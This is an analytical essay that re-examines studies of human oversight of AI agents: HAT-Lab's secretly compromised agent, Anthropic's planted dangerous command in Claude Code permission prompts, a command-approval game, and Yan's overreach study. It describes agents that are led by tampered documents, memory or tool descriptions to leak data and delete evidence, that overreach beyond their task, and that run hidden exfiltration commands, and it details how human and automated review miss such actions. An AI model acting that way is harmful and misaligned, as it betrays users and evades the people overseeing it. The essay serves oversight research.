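Li and colleagues give no counts for the scenario questions, so "the majority" could be anything from nine people to all 16. The uncertainty from such a small sample comes on top of this. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share in a wider population, and it works better in small samples than the more familiar method of adding and subtracting a margin of error. If *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are

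(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With nine of 16 people answering "no", *p* is 0.5625, and the interval for the share of users who would say "no" runs from about 33% to 77%.

| People who said "no" | Share of the sample | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 16 | 56% | 33% to 77% |
| 12 of 16 | 75% | 51% to 90% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 81% to 100% |

The interval would exclude one half only if at least 12 people said "no", and with 12 it would barely do so. The screening answers are similarly imprecise. Three of the 16 people were careful readers, which gives an interval from 7% to 43%, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, which gives an interval from 57% to 93%.

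These intervals also depend on the 16 people being a random sample of some wider group, but they were volunteers from mailing lists and LinkedIn, and most of them used agents daily. People with less experience might foresee fewer of the harms, though they might also be warier of agents.

The "maybe" answers also make it unclear how many people claimed to have foreseen a harm. If nine people said "no" to a scenario, that share could be anywhere from zero, if the other seven were all unsure, to 44% of the sample, if all seven expected the harm.

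Li and colleagues write that the majority did not expect the overreach "across all four vignettes", which most naturally means a majority in each scenario. If they meant a majority of all 64 answers, one scenario could have surprised fewer than half the participants. An estimate from the pooled answers would also be less precise than one from 64 people, because each person answered four times and someone surprised by one kind of overreach is probably more likely to be surprised by another.

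Separate counts would also have been the most useful result for prompt designers. If, for example, 15 people had not expected a change of effect, such as deleting after reading, and only nine had not expected a change of destination, that would be a reason to make prompts clearer about what the agent may do to a file before adding more detail about recipients.

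## Asking users whether anything seemed unusual in the HAT-Lab study

In the HAT-Lab study of February 2026, researchers secretly compromised an agent, had 303 people use it, and then asked them only whether anything about its output had seemed unusual. Because this question doesn't describe the harm, hindsight bias has much less influence on the answer than in the ConLeash study, where participants read about a harm before saying whether they had expected it.

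Also, the question measures whether people notice a problem after it has happened, rather than whether they anticipated it. People might miss a particular leak even if they already knew that agents can leak data, or spot one without ever having considered the possibility.

### Three tasks with a compromised agent

HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) is a research platform where people work with an agent on simulated inboxes, documents and web searches while the software logs what they do. The researchers recruited 329 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded 26 for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving poor answers. Of the remaining 303, about 89% had a degree, half used language models every day, and 119 worked in IT or other technical jobs.

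Each session lasted about 40 minutes. Participants first rated how much they trusted AI systems to do tasks accurately, how often they double-checked the results, and how confident they were that they could spot problems. About three quarters said they checked often or always, and about the same share were very or extremely confident. Participants then watched a tutorial that encouraged them to concentrate on the tasks as they normally would.

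Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, answering emails or comparing ways to travel. In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document it read, its stored information or the description of one of its tools. The agent might then favour the wrong candidate, overstate how depressed a patient was, or pass private information to an outsider. In tests, the tampering worked 98.9% of the time with GPT-4o, the model used in the study, so participants encountered a fault in nearly every task.

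Some of these faults were much easier to see than others. In the cover letter task, an odd spelling remained on the page. In the travel task, one company's price was too high, which participants could discover only by checking it themselves. In the email task, the agent deleted the evidence after leaking the information, so participants who noticed nothing may still have been paying close attention.

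### Noticing a problem and explaining it

The questionnaire for the cover letter task includes the question "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable", with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". Participants who answer "yes" or "unsure" then describe what they noticed. The researchers counted both answers as noticing. They counted a response as correct identification only if it also described the mechanism behind the attack.

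Suppose three people have finished the medical task. The first answers "unsure" because she finds the report's tone cold. The second answers "yes" and writes that the depression score is too high for the patient's answers. The third answers "yes" and writes that the patient's questionnaire must have contained hidden instructions. All three count as having noticed, even though the first missed the fault. The second knows enough to stop the report from going out, but only the third clearly counts as having identified the fault.

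So the first score is too generous and the second is probably too strict. Among people who had seen only a static notice about risks, the researchers report noticing at 8.6% and correct identification at 2.7%. (They sometimes call the 2.7% a perception rate, which is their usual name for noticing, so it can look like a second and contradictory measurement of the same thing.)

The order of the questions may also have made participants suspicious. After asking what seemed unusual, the cover letter questionnaire tells participants that one letter contained manipulated content and asks how severe they consider this type of problem. If the other questionnaires follow the same pattern, participants learned about the first manipulation before they answered questions about the second, and the share who would notice without that hint could be even lower. Analysing only each person's first task would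 settle this.

### Counting tasks or people

The researchers describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but this doesn't fit their other figures. When they compare the attitudes of people who perceived an attack with those of people who didn't, they count 85 of the 303 (28%) as having perceived one. If the noticing rates for the three kinds of warning were shares of people, the total would be between 40 and 55 people, depending on which published group sizes are used.

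There are two sets of group sizes. The description of the method gives 101, 103 and 99 people for the three warnings, while the tables of results give 183, 60 and 60. Multiplying the second set by three tasks per person gives whole numbers that reproduce every published noticing rate:

| Warning | People | Tasks | Tasks in which a person noticed something | Noticing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
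| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |
| All | 303 | 909 | 128 | 14.1% |

The researchers reported the rates, and the task counts are calculated from them. No whole number gives 20.0% of a group of 103 or 25.0% of a group of 99. The overall rate of 14.1% also fits only the second set of sizes, so the 8.6% is almost certainly a share of tasks.

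In the group with the static notice, the 47 tasks could come from as few as 16 people or as many as 47, so between 9% and 26% of the group noticed something at least once. That is still a minority, but it may be considerably larger than the headline figure of 8.6%.

Some participants were evidently more alert than others, or more willing to answer "yes". If everyone who saw a given warning had been equally likely to notice something in each task, about 107 people should have done so at least once. Only 85 did, so the noticing was concentrated in fewer people than chance would produce.

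The researchers say they assigned people to the three warnings at random, but giving everyone an equal chance of each warning would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. They may have run part of the study with only the static notice and added the other warnings later. In that case, the groups might differ in more than the warning they saw.

### What the three warnings changed

The static notice appeared once, at the start, like a cookie banner. Only 24% of the people who got it noticed it. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside each of the agent's responses. The interrupting alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

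Participants noticed something more than twice as often with the reminder as with the static notice. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 18. The 5-point advantage of the alert over the reminder is much less certain, because a difference that size could easily arise by chance with 180 tasks in each group. (Even these calculations are slightly too optimistic, since they treat three tasks by the same person as if they came from three people.)

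The alert seemed to help more in some tasks than in others. With the alert, the noticing rate was 40% in the cover letter task and 50% in the web search task, compared with 6.3% and 9.8% under the static notice. In the travel and email tasks it was 15%, compared with 7.9% and 9.3%. The researchers attribute this difference to the effort of checking, since a reader can inspect a letter at a glance but has to investigate a price or an email. This explanation is reasonable, but the email agent had also deleted what a careful participant would have looked for. The alert percentages are consistent with groups of 20 people per task, in which case 40% would be eight people and 15% would be three, and their 95% intervals overlap.

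The alert appeared because the output was suspicious, yet in three quarters of the tasks participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. They may have dismissed the alert without reading it, or read it, looked at the output and decided it was fine. They may also have thought the question was about the agent's work, not the alert. Some of those who answered "yes" may only have been repeating the alert's warning.

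### How often would people notice a problem that wasn't there?

All nine tasks contained a fault, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. Some people would presumably have called a cover letter with no fault unusual or questionable, so the study cannot show how many of the 8.6% had detected a fault.

Psychologists face the same problem when they study inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to report something obvious in front of them. In the best-known experiment, about half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes didn't report a person in a gorilla suit. Psychologists usually ask participants whether they noticed anything unusual, a question much like HAT-Lab's. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested that question in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In three of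 the experiments, some participants were shown nothing unexpected but still answered the question.

This makes it possible to separate sensitivity, or how well people can tell the two situations apart, from bias, or how ready they are to say "yes". If *H* is the share who say "yes" when something was there, *FA* is the share who say "yes" when nothing was, and *z* converts each share into its position on a standard normal curve, then

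sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A *d′* of zero means people can't tell the difference. A positive *c* means they lean towards "no". In the largest experiment, 71% said "yes" when a coloured shape had crossed the screen and 7.2% said "yes" when none had, which gives a *d′* of 2.01 and a *c* of 0.45.

Suppose HAT-Lab's participants would also have called 7.2% of good outputs unusual. The noticing rate of 8.6% would then give a *d′* of only about 0.1, meaning that they could barely tell faulty work from good. The true false-alarm rate could be quite different, since judging a cover letter is unlike watching shapes on a screen, and HAT-Lab also counted "unsure" as noticing. Without that rate, the 8.6% is weak evidence of how well participants detected faults.

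The same applies to the warnings, since a reminder beside every response could make people better at finding faults or readier to call anything unusual. If people with the reminder would have called 7.2% of good outputs unusual, their 20% noticing rate would give a *d′* of 0.62, a modest ability to detect faults. If they would have called 18% of good outputs unusual, *d′* would be about 0.07.

Correct identification of the attack rose from 2.7% with the static notice to 17.2% with the alert. People can't explain an attack just by being more willing to say "yes", so the alert probably did more than make them suspicious of everything. But the dialog may have given away some of the explanation.

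A smaller study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), has the comparison that HAT-Lab lacks. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes silently flawed and sometimes visibly failing. The study recorded where participants looked as well as what they did. If people inspect flawed code no more closely than correct code, that is good evidence that they haven't noticed the flaw, whatever they say afterwards.

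### Why a "no" is hard to interpret

Someone who has noticed something may still answer "no". Nartker and colleagues found a bias towards "no" in all three experiments where they could measure it. They also asked participants who denied seeing an unexpected line to say which side of the screen it had been on, and 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even people who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

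They suggest several reasons for this caution. People may doubt what they saw, or doubt that it counts as unusual. They may expect a follow-up question they can't answer. They may also worry that admitting they noticed something will suggest they weren't concentrating on the task.

All of these could apply to HAT-Lab, and the last might be stronger there because participants had just used the agent's output to complete a task. Saying that the output looked questionable could raise the question of why they hadn't fixed it. Participants who answered "yes" also had to write a description, while those who answered "no" could enter "N/A". This gives Prolific workers an incentive to answer "no", especially in their second and third tasks, when they know that a "yes" means more writing.

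People also need a rough idea of a normal result before they can call one unusual, which is difficult with agents. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people's sense of what counted as correct was often subjective and shifted as a computer-use agent worked through a task. A participant who asked for a comparison of travel options but had no expectation about prices would have no reason to find any price odd.

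HAT-Lab could have adapted the follow-up about the line by showing participants two versions of the agent's output, one sound and one faulty, and asking which looked wrong. This would test whether people can see the fault when they look for it. Participants who answer the original question by saying that nothing seemed unusual may have been unable to see the fault, or may not have thought to look for one.

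### Trust after a missed problem

At the end of the session, participants said how their trust in AI systems had changed. Many who had missed every fault said it had gone up, especially those who had seen the reminder or the alert rather than only the static notice. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". The researchers conclude that people took the warnings as a sign of a good system and overlooked their content.

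Similarly, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface designed to help people find errors in an agent's work raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Whether the extra trust was a mistake depends on what people were trusting. An agent with a working alarm is safer than the same agent without one, but only if the user responds to the alarm. These participants apparently hadn't, so their extra trust was hard to justify. But the question asked about AI systems in general, and it came after a session that had probably told participants about each manipulation, so some may have meant that they felt better prepared. The researchers had also asked people to rate their trust before the tasks, and repeating that question at the end would have measured the change better than asking people to judge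 it themselves.

The related claim that people value being interrupted has weaker support than it seems. The alert group rated the experience as more pleasant than the other groups did, but mostly because of high ratings from people who had missed the faults, who averaged 4.59 out of 5. Those who had noticed a fault averaged 3.96, about the same as those who had noticed one in the reminder group (3.87) or the static notice group (3.86).

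### Confidence, experience and noticing

Participants who had begun the study more confident in their ability to spot problems were no better at it. The least confident quarter, who had rated themselves 3 or lower, noticed something in 8.89% of tasks, compared with 8.04% for everyone else. (In their discussion, the researchers attach these two figures to the wrong groups.)

The percentages correspond to 20 of 225 tasks and 55 of 684, or 75 tasks in total. The overall noticing rate implies 128, so this comparison must use a narrower definition of noticing. On these figures, the 95% interval runs from the confident people noticing about 5 points less often to about 3 points more often. A strong link between confidence and noticing is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. In the researchers' other comparison, average confidence was also similar, at 3.98 for people who perceived at least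 one attack and 4.03 for people who perceived none.

This is close to an awareness gap, because it compares the awareness people claimed with the awareness the same people showed. But participants had rated their confidence about AI errors in general, and most errors they meet are probably easier to find than a deliberately hidden manipulation, so they may have been right about the errors they had in mind.

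A question asked after each task is a more direct measure, because it was about the particular output that had the fault. In the cover letter version, participants rated how far they trusted the letters to be professional and fit to submit. Judging by the published percentages, 840 of the 909 trust ratings across all the tasks were at least "moderately". However, a letter with one odd spelling may deserve moderate trust.

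The researchers treat low trust in an output as a predictor of noticing something unusual, because people noticed something in 23.19% of the tasks where they distrusted the output and 7.02% of the others. But noticing something could just as easily have caused the distrust. Someone who has found a mistake in a letter will trust the letter less, and participants answered the questions about trust and noticing in the same questionnaire. The same doubt applies to the finding that people who relied on their own judgement noticed more.

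Attitudes measured before the tasks avoid this problem, but the results are inconsistent. People who perceived an attack started with slightly lower trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 versus 3.96), yet another analysis in the same study found that initial trust made no difference. For self-reported checking, the *p*-value is 0.045 in the text and 0.054 in the table, and only the first is below the usual threshold for significance.

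The researchers also claim that experts did worse, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". With the static notice, IT and technical professionals noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other participants. The gap was similar for the other two warnings. Across all 909 tasks, the rates were 12.3% and 15.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This comparison doesn't really measure expertise in the task, either, because a programmer counts as a professional when booking a taxi and a doctor counts as a general user when reviewing a medical report. The two programming tasks are a fairer test. In one, no professionals noticed anything unusual, compared with 8.1% of general users. In the other, 9.1% of professionals did, compared with 13.5% of general users. But the general users' percentages would fit a group of 37, in which case three people noticed something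 in the first task and five in the second. The evidence is stronger that people with postgraduate degrees noticed less (4.64% against 10.68%), though a degree in another subject doesn't prepare someone to find a fault in an agent's code.

The more cautious conclusion is that professional experience gave no visible protection. That still matters, because professionals often feel sure of themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.0% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour. Nobody checked whether they did, and almost half of the practitioners interviewed for the same study described their understanding as partial or absent. In the survey, 62.6% also said they had questioned whether an agent was really doing what it claimed.

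### Does knowing about a risk fail to change what people do?

The medical task got the highest severity rating of the nine, 4.33 out of 5, but participants noticed its fault only 7.3% of the time. The researchers call this an "Awareness-Action Gap" and conclude that users know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely.

The two figures don't establish this. An accountant can know that a misplaced decimal point in a tax return is serious and still overlook one, because finding it requires looking at the right line and knowing what it should contain. The medical fault was a wrong score in an otherwise normal report, so a participant who took the task very seriously could miss it without deciding to take a risk.

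It is also unclear whether participants were thinking about the danger while they worked. In the cover letter questionnaire, the severity question comes after the disclosure that the content had been manipulated. If the medical version uses the same order, the 4.33 reflects how participants judged tampering they had just been told about. They might have given a much lower rating if asked halfway through the report.

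However, the researchers also found that, across the nine tasks, people noticed more in those they rated as more severe. Perhaps people check dangerous work more carefully, in which case awareness of risk does affect behaviour and the medical task is an exception. Or perhaps people who spotted a fault then rated it as more serious. These results can't show which explanation is right, because there were only nine tasks and their faults differed in how visible they were.

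Participants could notice a fault without acting on it, and none of the study's main measures records whether they corrected the output, refused to use it or submitted it anyway. The closest measure is a question about future behaviour. More than 90% of the people who had noticed a fault with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious, but this is stated awareness, and nobody followed them up. A gap between awareness and action would mean that some people recognised a fault and used the output regardless. HAT-Lab logs participants' clicks and messages, so its records may well include such cases.

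## Planting one dangerous command among routine approvals

HAT-Lab's participants could notice a fault and do nothing about it, but users must answer a permission prompt. Researchers can therefore plant a dangerous command in a prompt and record whether people approve it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code, and 143 of them blocked the command.

### One altered prompt per session

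Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a "clearly dangerous" command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

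Anthropic also put the same commands through automated review, in which a model decides whether an action may run. Automated review blocked 937 of them, or 89%, while the testers blocked 13.6%. With this many testers, the 95% interval for their figure runs only from 12% to 16%. Anthropic reports how many commands only the tester or only automated review blocked, and the other numbers follow from these:

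| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to automated review would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that automated review caught, but 5% of the ones it missed. Anthropic calls all the commands clearly dangerous, but some were probably harder than others for both people and the model to recognise.

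Anthropic doesn't list the commands, give an example or explain who judged them to be dangerous. This makes it harder to interpret both the testers' score and the comparison with automated review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, automated review uses more than twenty rules about what to block, so it would have an advantage on commands that closely matched those rules. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that automated review missed more than Anthropic had reported when tasks were designed to leave unclear how much the user had authorised.

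Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time. Differences between testers may also explain it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more testers who approve without reading, since they get through prompts faster. Choosing at random when the dangerous command appeared would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the timing or how many testers were in each group.

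The study also can't show how carefulness varies from person to person, because it has only one decision from each. One tester in seven may read every command while the rest read none, or every tester may catch about one danger in seven.

Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default in its own product, a change it announced in the same post. The post doesn't include the underlying data. It calls the participants "professional testers", but a chart caption calls them "paid developers", so their level of programming experience is unclear.

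In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepted that people can't stay safe by approving actions every few steps. He objected that automated review still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in content that the agent reads. His example of such an attack was an instruction to download files with a helper program before running a project's tests. The helper program secretly steals data, but the command to run it looks routine. An experiment that plants only clearly dangerous commands can't show how people or automated review would handle a command like this.

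The testers had little to lose, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This suggests that manual approval also fails to prevent some harm when the stakes are real. But users chose their own mode, and the two modes may attract different people and work. The flagged sessions also don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

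### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use; it had earlier put the figure at roughly 93%. Many users probably do click through without reviewing each command, as Anthropic infers from the 97%, but the approval rate is almost no evidence of this.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who blocks only that one approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looks approves 100%. The actual approval rate is 97%, so users refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, and at least 29 of those are harmless. People refuse harmless actions for many reasons, such as wanting the agent to try something else. Catching the one dangerous action lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

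The 97% figure also leaves out many decisions because users had turned off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The people who dislike prompts most may therefore contribute the fewest decisions to the figure.

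Users who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans an agent proposes for a piece of work. The contrast shows that users don't agree to everything. But users have many reasons to want a different plan, and far fewer to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. Without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection, we can't tell whether users examined the plans or the commands more carefully.

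### Ability to spot danger and readiness to block

The planted command is better evidence than the approval rate because the researchers know that testers should have blocked it. Still, like HAT-Lab's noticing rate, the 13.6% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which here is the share of harmless commands that testers blocked. Anthropic doesn't report this rate, although it could have calculated it from the harmless prompts in every session.

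The measures *d′* and *c*, which Nartker and colleagues used for unexpected shapes on a screen, come from signal detection theory. Applied to permission prompts, the theory assumes that every command arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. The levels of suspicion for routine and dangerous commands form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for dangerous commands. The reviewer blocks any command that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the threshold, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards approving.

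Suppose the testers blocked 3% of harmless commands, which is the overall refusal rate in ordinary use. Then

*d′* = *z*(0.136) − *z*(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

*c* = −½[*z*(0.136) + *z*(0.03)] = −½(−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

A *d′* of 0.78 means that testers had a modest ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If testers with this ability saw one of each and had to say which was dangerous, they would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A *c* of 1.49 means that they leaned strongly towards approval. With the same ability but no such leaning, they would have blocked 65% of the dangerous commands and 35% of the harmless ones.

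The 3% is an assumption, and the results for other false-alarm rates are quite different:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.48 | 1.84 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |

The criterion is well above zero in every row, while sensitivity ranges from nothing to fairly good. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that testers were reluctant to block commands than that they couldn't recognise a dangerous one. (These calculations also treat 1,053 people as one average reviewer, which would be misleading if a few read everything and the rest read nothing.)

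The fall from 17% to 5% could likewise come from a change in the criterion alone. With *d′* constant at 0.78, it would occur if testers blocked about 4% of harmless commands early on and 0.8% later. Testers would have become readier to approve both harmless and dangerous commands while remaining equally good at telling them apart.

Anthropic doesn't give automated review's false-alarm rate in this experiment either. In an earlier Anthropic test, automated review blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 by the company's employees. But even if it had blocked 10% of the harmless commands in this experiment, its *d′* would have been 2.5. To match that, the testers would have had to block only about one harmless command in 6,500. So automated review was almost certainly better at recognising these particular commands, not just more likely to block commands in general.

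### A browser game with far more danger

*Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a post on the developer's blog scalex.dev, introduced a one-minute browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. The post told visitors they were the last line of defence and asked how well they could spot dangerous commands under time pressure, so its data come from people who knew they were looking for danger.

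The results, in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, cover over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per run. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, and the average player missed one in three of them. Anthropic's testers missed 86%. (The share of all dangerous commands that players approved was probably somewhat below a third, because the miss rates for the four types of danger were 12%, 24%, 33% and 35%.)

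Players achieved this partly by blocking harmless commands. They caught every danger in 35.2% of cases, but in only 20.8% of cases did they do so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a command that deletes old build files 45% of the time, although programmers often run it before a new build. The blog doesn't include an overall false-alarm rate. If it was about 36%, players had a *d′* of 0.78, the same as Anthropic's testers on the assumption above. The two groups would then have been equally good at recognising danger and differed only in how readily they blocked commands.

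The game is weaker evidence about ordinary use than Anthropic's experiment, and its developer notes that real threats are much rarer than in the game. Players volunteered and had no project of their own at stake. Someone could play repeatedly and learn the 37 dangerous commands. Mistakes also hurt a player's score and froze the game for a couple of seconds, whereas Anthropic doesn't mention any penalty for its testers.

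The developer also decided what counted as dangerous, and some players disagreed. One command displays the settings file for the user's terminal, where some programmers keep passwords or access keys and others keep nothing secret. Players approved the command 45.9% of the time, and for some of them that would have been the right decision on their own computers.

### How rarity, warnings and time pressure change decisions

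Before the altered prompt appeared, Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect a dangerous command. In a session with 50 prompts, one dangerous command would be 2% of them, compared with 34% in the game. Psychologists have for years studied how the rarity of targets affects visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%. Misses rose from 7% to 30%.

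Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was consistent. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the shift, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

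In Wolfe's experiment, rarity raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, a shift of 0.95 in *z*. The same shift would raise the game's miss rate from about 34% to about 70%, most of the way to the testers' 86%. This is only a rough indication of how much rarity could matter for permission prompts, because reading a command is different from searching a picture and the game's starting point was 34% danger, while Wolfe's was 50%.

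Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the criterion more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some of the studies they review, rarity had little or no effect on the criterion without feedback. The game's freezes gave players this kind of feedback, which would have taught them that danger was common, but testers who approved the altered prompt saw no harm follow. Visual search experiments may therefore overstate how rarity affects people approving an agent's commands.

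The warning probably mattered too. Players knew they were looking for dangerous commands and had nothing else to do, while the testers had a coding task that each prompt interrupted. The rarity of dangerous commands and the lack of a warning would both have made testers readier to approve, and comparing the two studies can't separate these effects. An experiment could separate them by warning half of the testers while keeping one dangerous command per session.

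Time pressure is less likely to explain why players missed fewer dangers, since hurrying should make people miss more. Players' miss rates did rise towards the end of a run, perhaps because they were tired or rushing to fit in more commands before the clock ran out. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of time limits, but they point out that tasks with strict limits may also be easier in other ways. The kind of pressure also differed, because the game's clock hurried players through the prompts, which were their whole task, while a tester who wanted to finish the coding could save time by not reading the prompts at all.

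### Inattention, misunderstanding or indifference

Suppose a planted command would display a file containing the access keys to someone's cloud computing account. One tester approves it without reading it. Another reads it but doesn't know what is in the file. A third knows what it does, but approves it because the computer belongs to the study and has no valuable keys on it. The vendor would record a miss for all three. Fewer prompts might help the first tester and a clearer description might help the second, but the third already understands the risk and doesn't care about it in this setting.

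The game's results suggest that inattention only partly explains why players missed dangerous commands. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as one that reads stored access keys. Players faced both kinds under the same time pressure, so some dangers must have been harder to recognise.

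Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever instructions the project has stored under the name "analyze". The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included those instructions, one of which sent data to an outside address. Some players may not have read the history, while others may have read it without understanding that line. Across three commands of this kind, the miss rate was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to steal data or run malicious code.

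In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked the dangerous command less often after 50 prompts. The drop more likely involves attention or willingness to refuse than understanding, because people don't forget what a command does during a session. But this holds only if the testers who saw the command late were similar to those who saw it early.

Anthropic doesn't report asking the testers what they thought the command did or how well they understood the prompts. The testers' decisions measure demonstrated awareness, but without a measure of stated awareness to compare it with, the experiment can't measure an awareness gap. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that researchers still know little about how software practitioners assess individual permission requests.

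Blocking the command doesn't prove understanding either. If testers refused 3% of prompts regardless of content, about 32 of the 143 who blocked the dangerous command would have blocked a harmless one in its place.

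## Comparing stated preferences with approvals over a simulated day

In Yan's study of August 2026, 113 people said which kinds of action an agent should take automatically, which it should check with them first and which it should never take. They then supervised the agent through a simulated day, during which it attempted seven actions outside its task. Participants who had set their own rules let more of these through than participants in the other two groups. Anthropic's testers each made only one decision, about a planted command, and Anthropic doesn't report asking what they wanted from an agent.

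Approving one of the seven actions could be a mistake or a sensible choice, because none was as dangerous as deleting a whole disk. They included phoning an airport and buying $12 of travel insurance.

### Eighteen actions and three permission designs

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a company that runs online studies, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Participants received $10 and took about 11 minutes. They read that an assistant would sort out their inbox and calendar, get them to the airport and finish their trip plans. They also read that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant".

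Of the 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for these goals, such as replying to a dinner host and booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the actions, but they gave permission in different ways:

- In the every-action group, 34 people allowed or denied each action.
- In the automated-review group, a model had judged every action before the study began. Eight ran automatically, and the 44 participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
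- In the rules group, 35 people first set four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
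| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 39.6% is 97 of the 245 overreach actions that the rules group faced. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the every-action group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the automated-review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

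The figure for automated review is a poor measure of the model's performance, because the model flagged all seven overreach actions and left people to decide whether to approve them. People approved 46% of these actions. If the model had refused every action it flagged, no overreach would have run, but the user would have missed the ride to the airport, because the model also flagged three necessary actions.

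Yan's study includes a false-alarm rate, which the HAT-Lab and Anthropic studies lacked. The every-action group blocked 59.6% of overreach and only 5.9% of necessary actions, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8. These participants clearly distinguished the two kinds of action. But *d′* here measures how closely their decisions matched Yan's labels, not how well they recognised danger. Someone who refused the insurance may have noticed that nobody had requested it, or may just not have wanted it.

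### What the task called for and what the user wanted

Yan's overreach label depends only on task authorisation, or whether the assigned task required the action. Participants' personal preferences are a separate standard.

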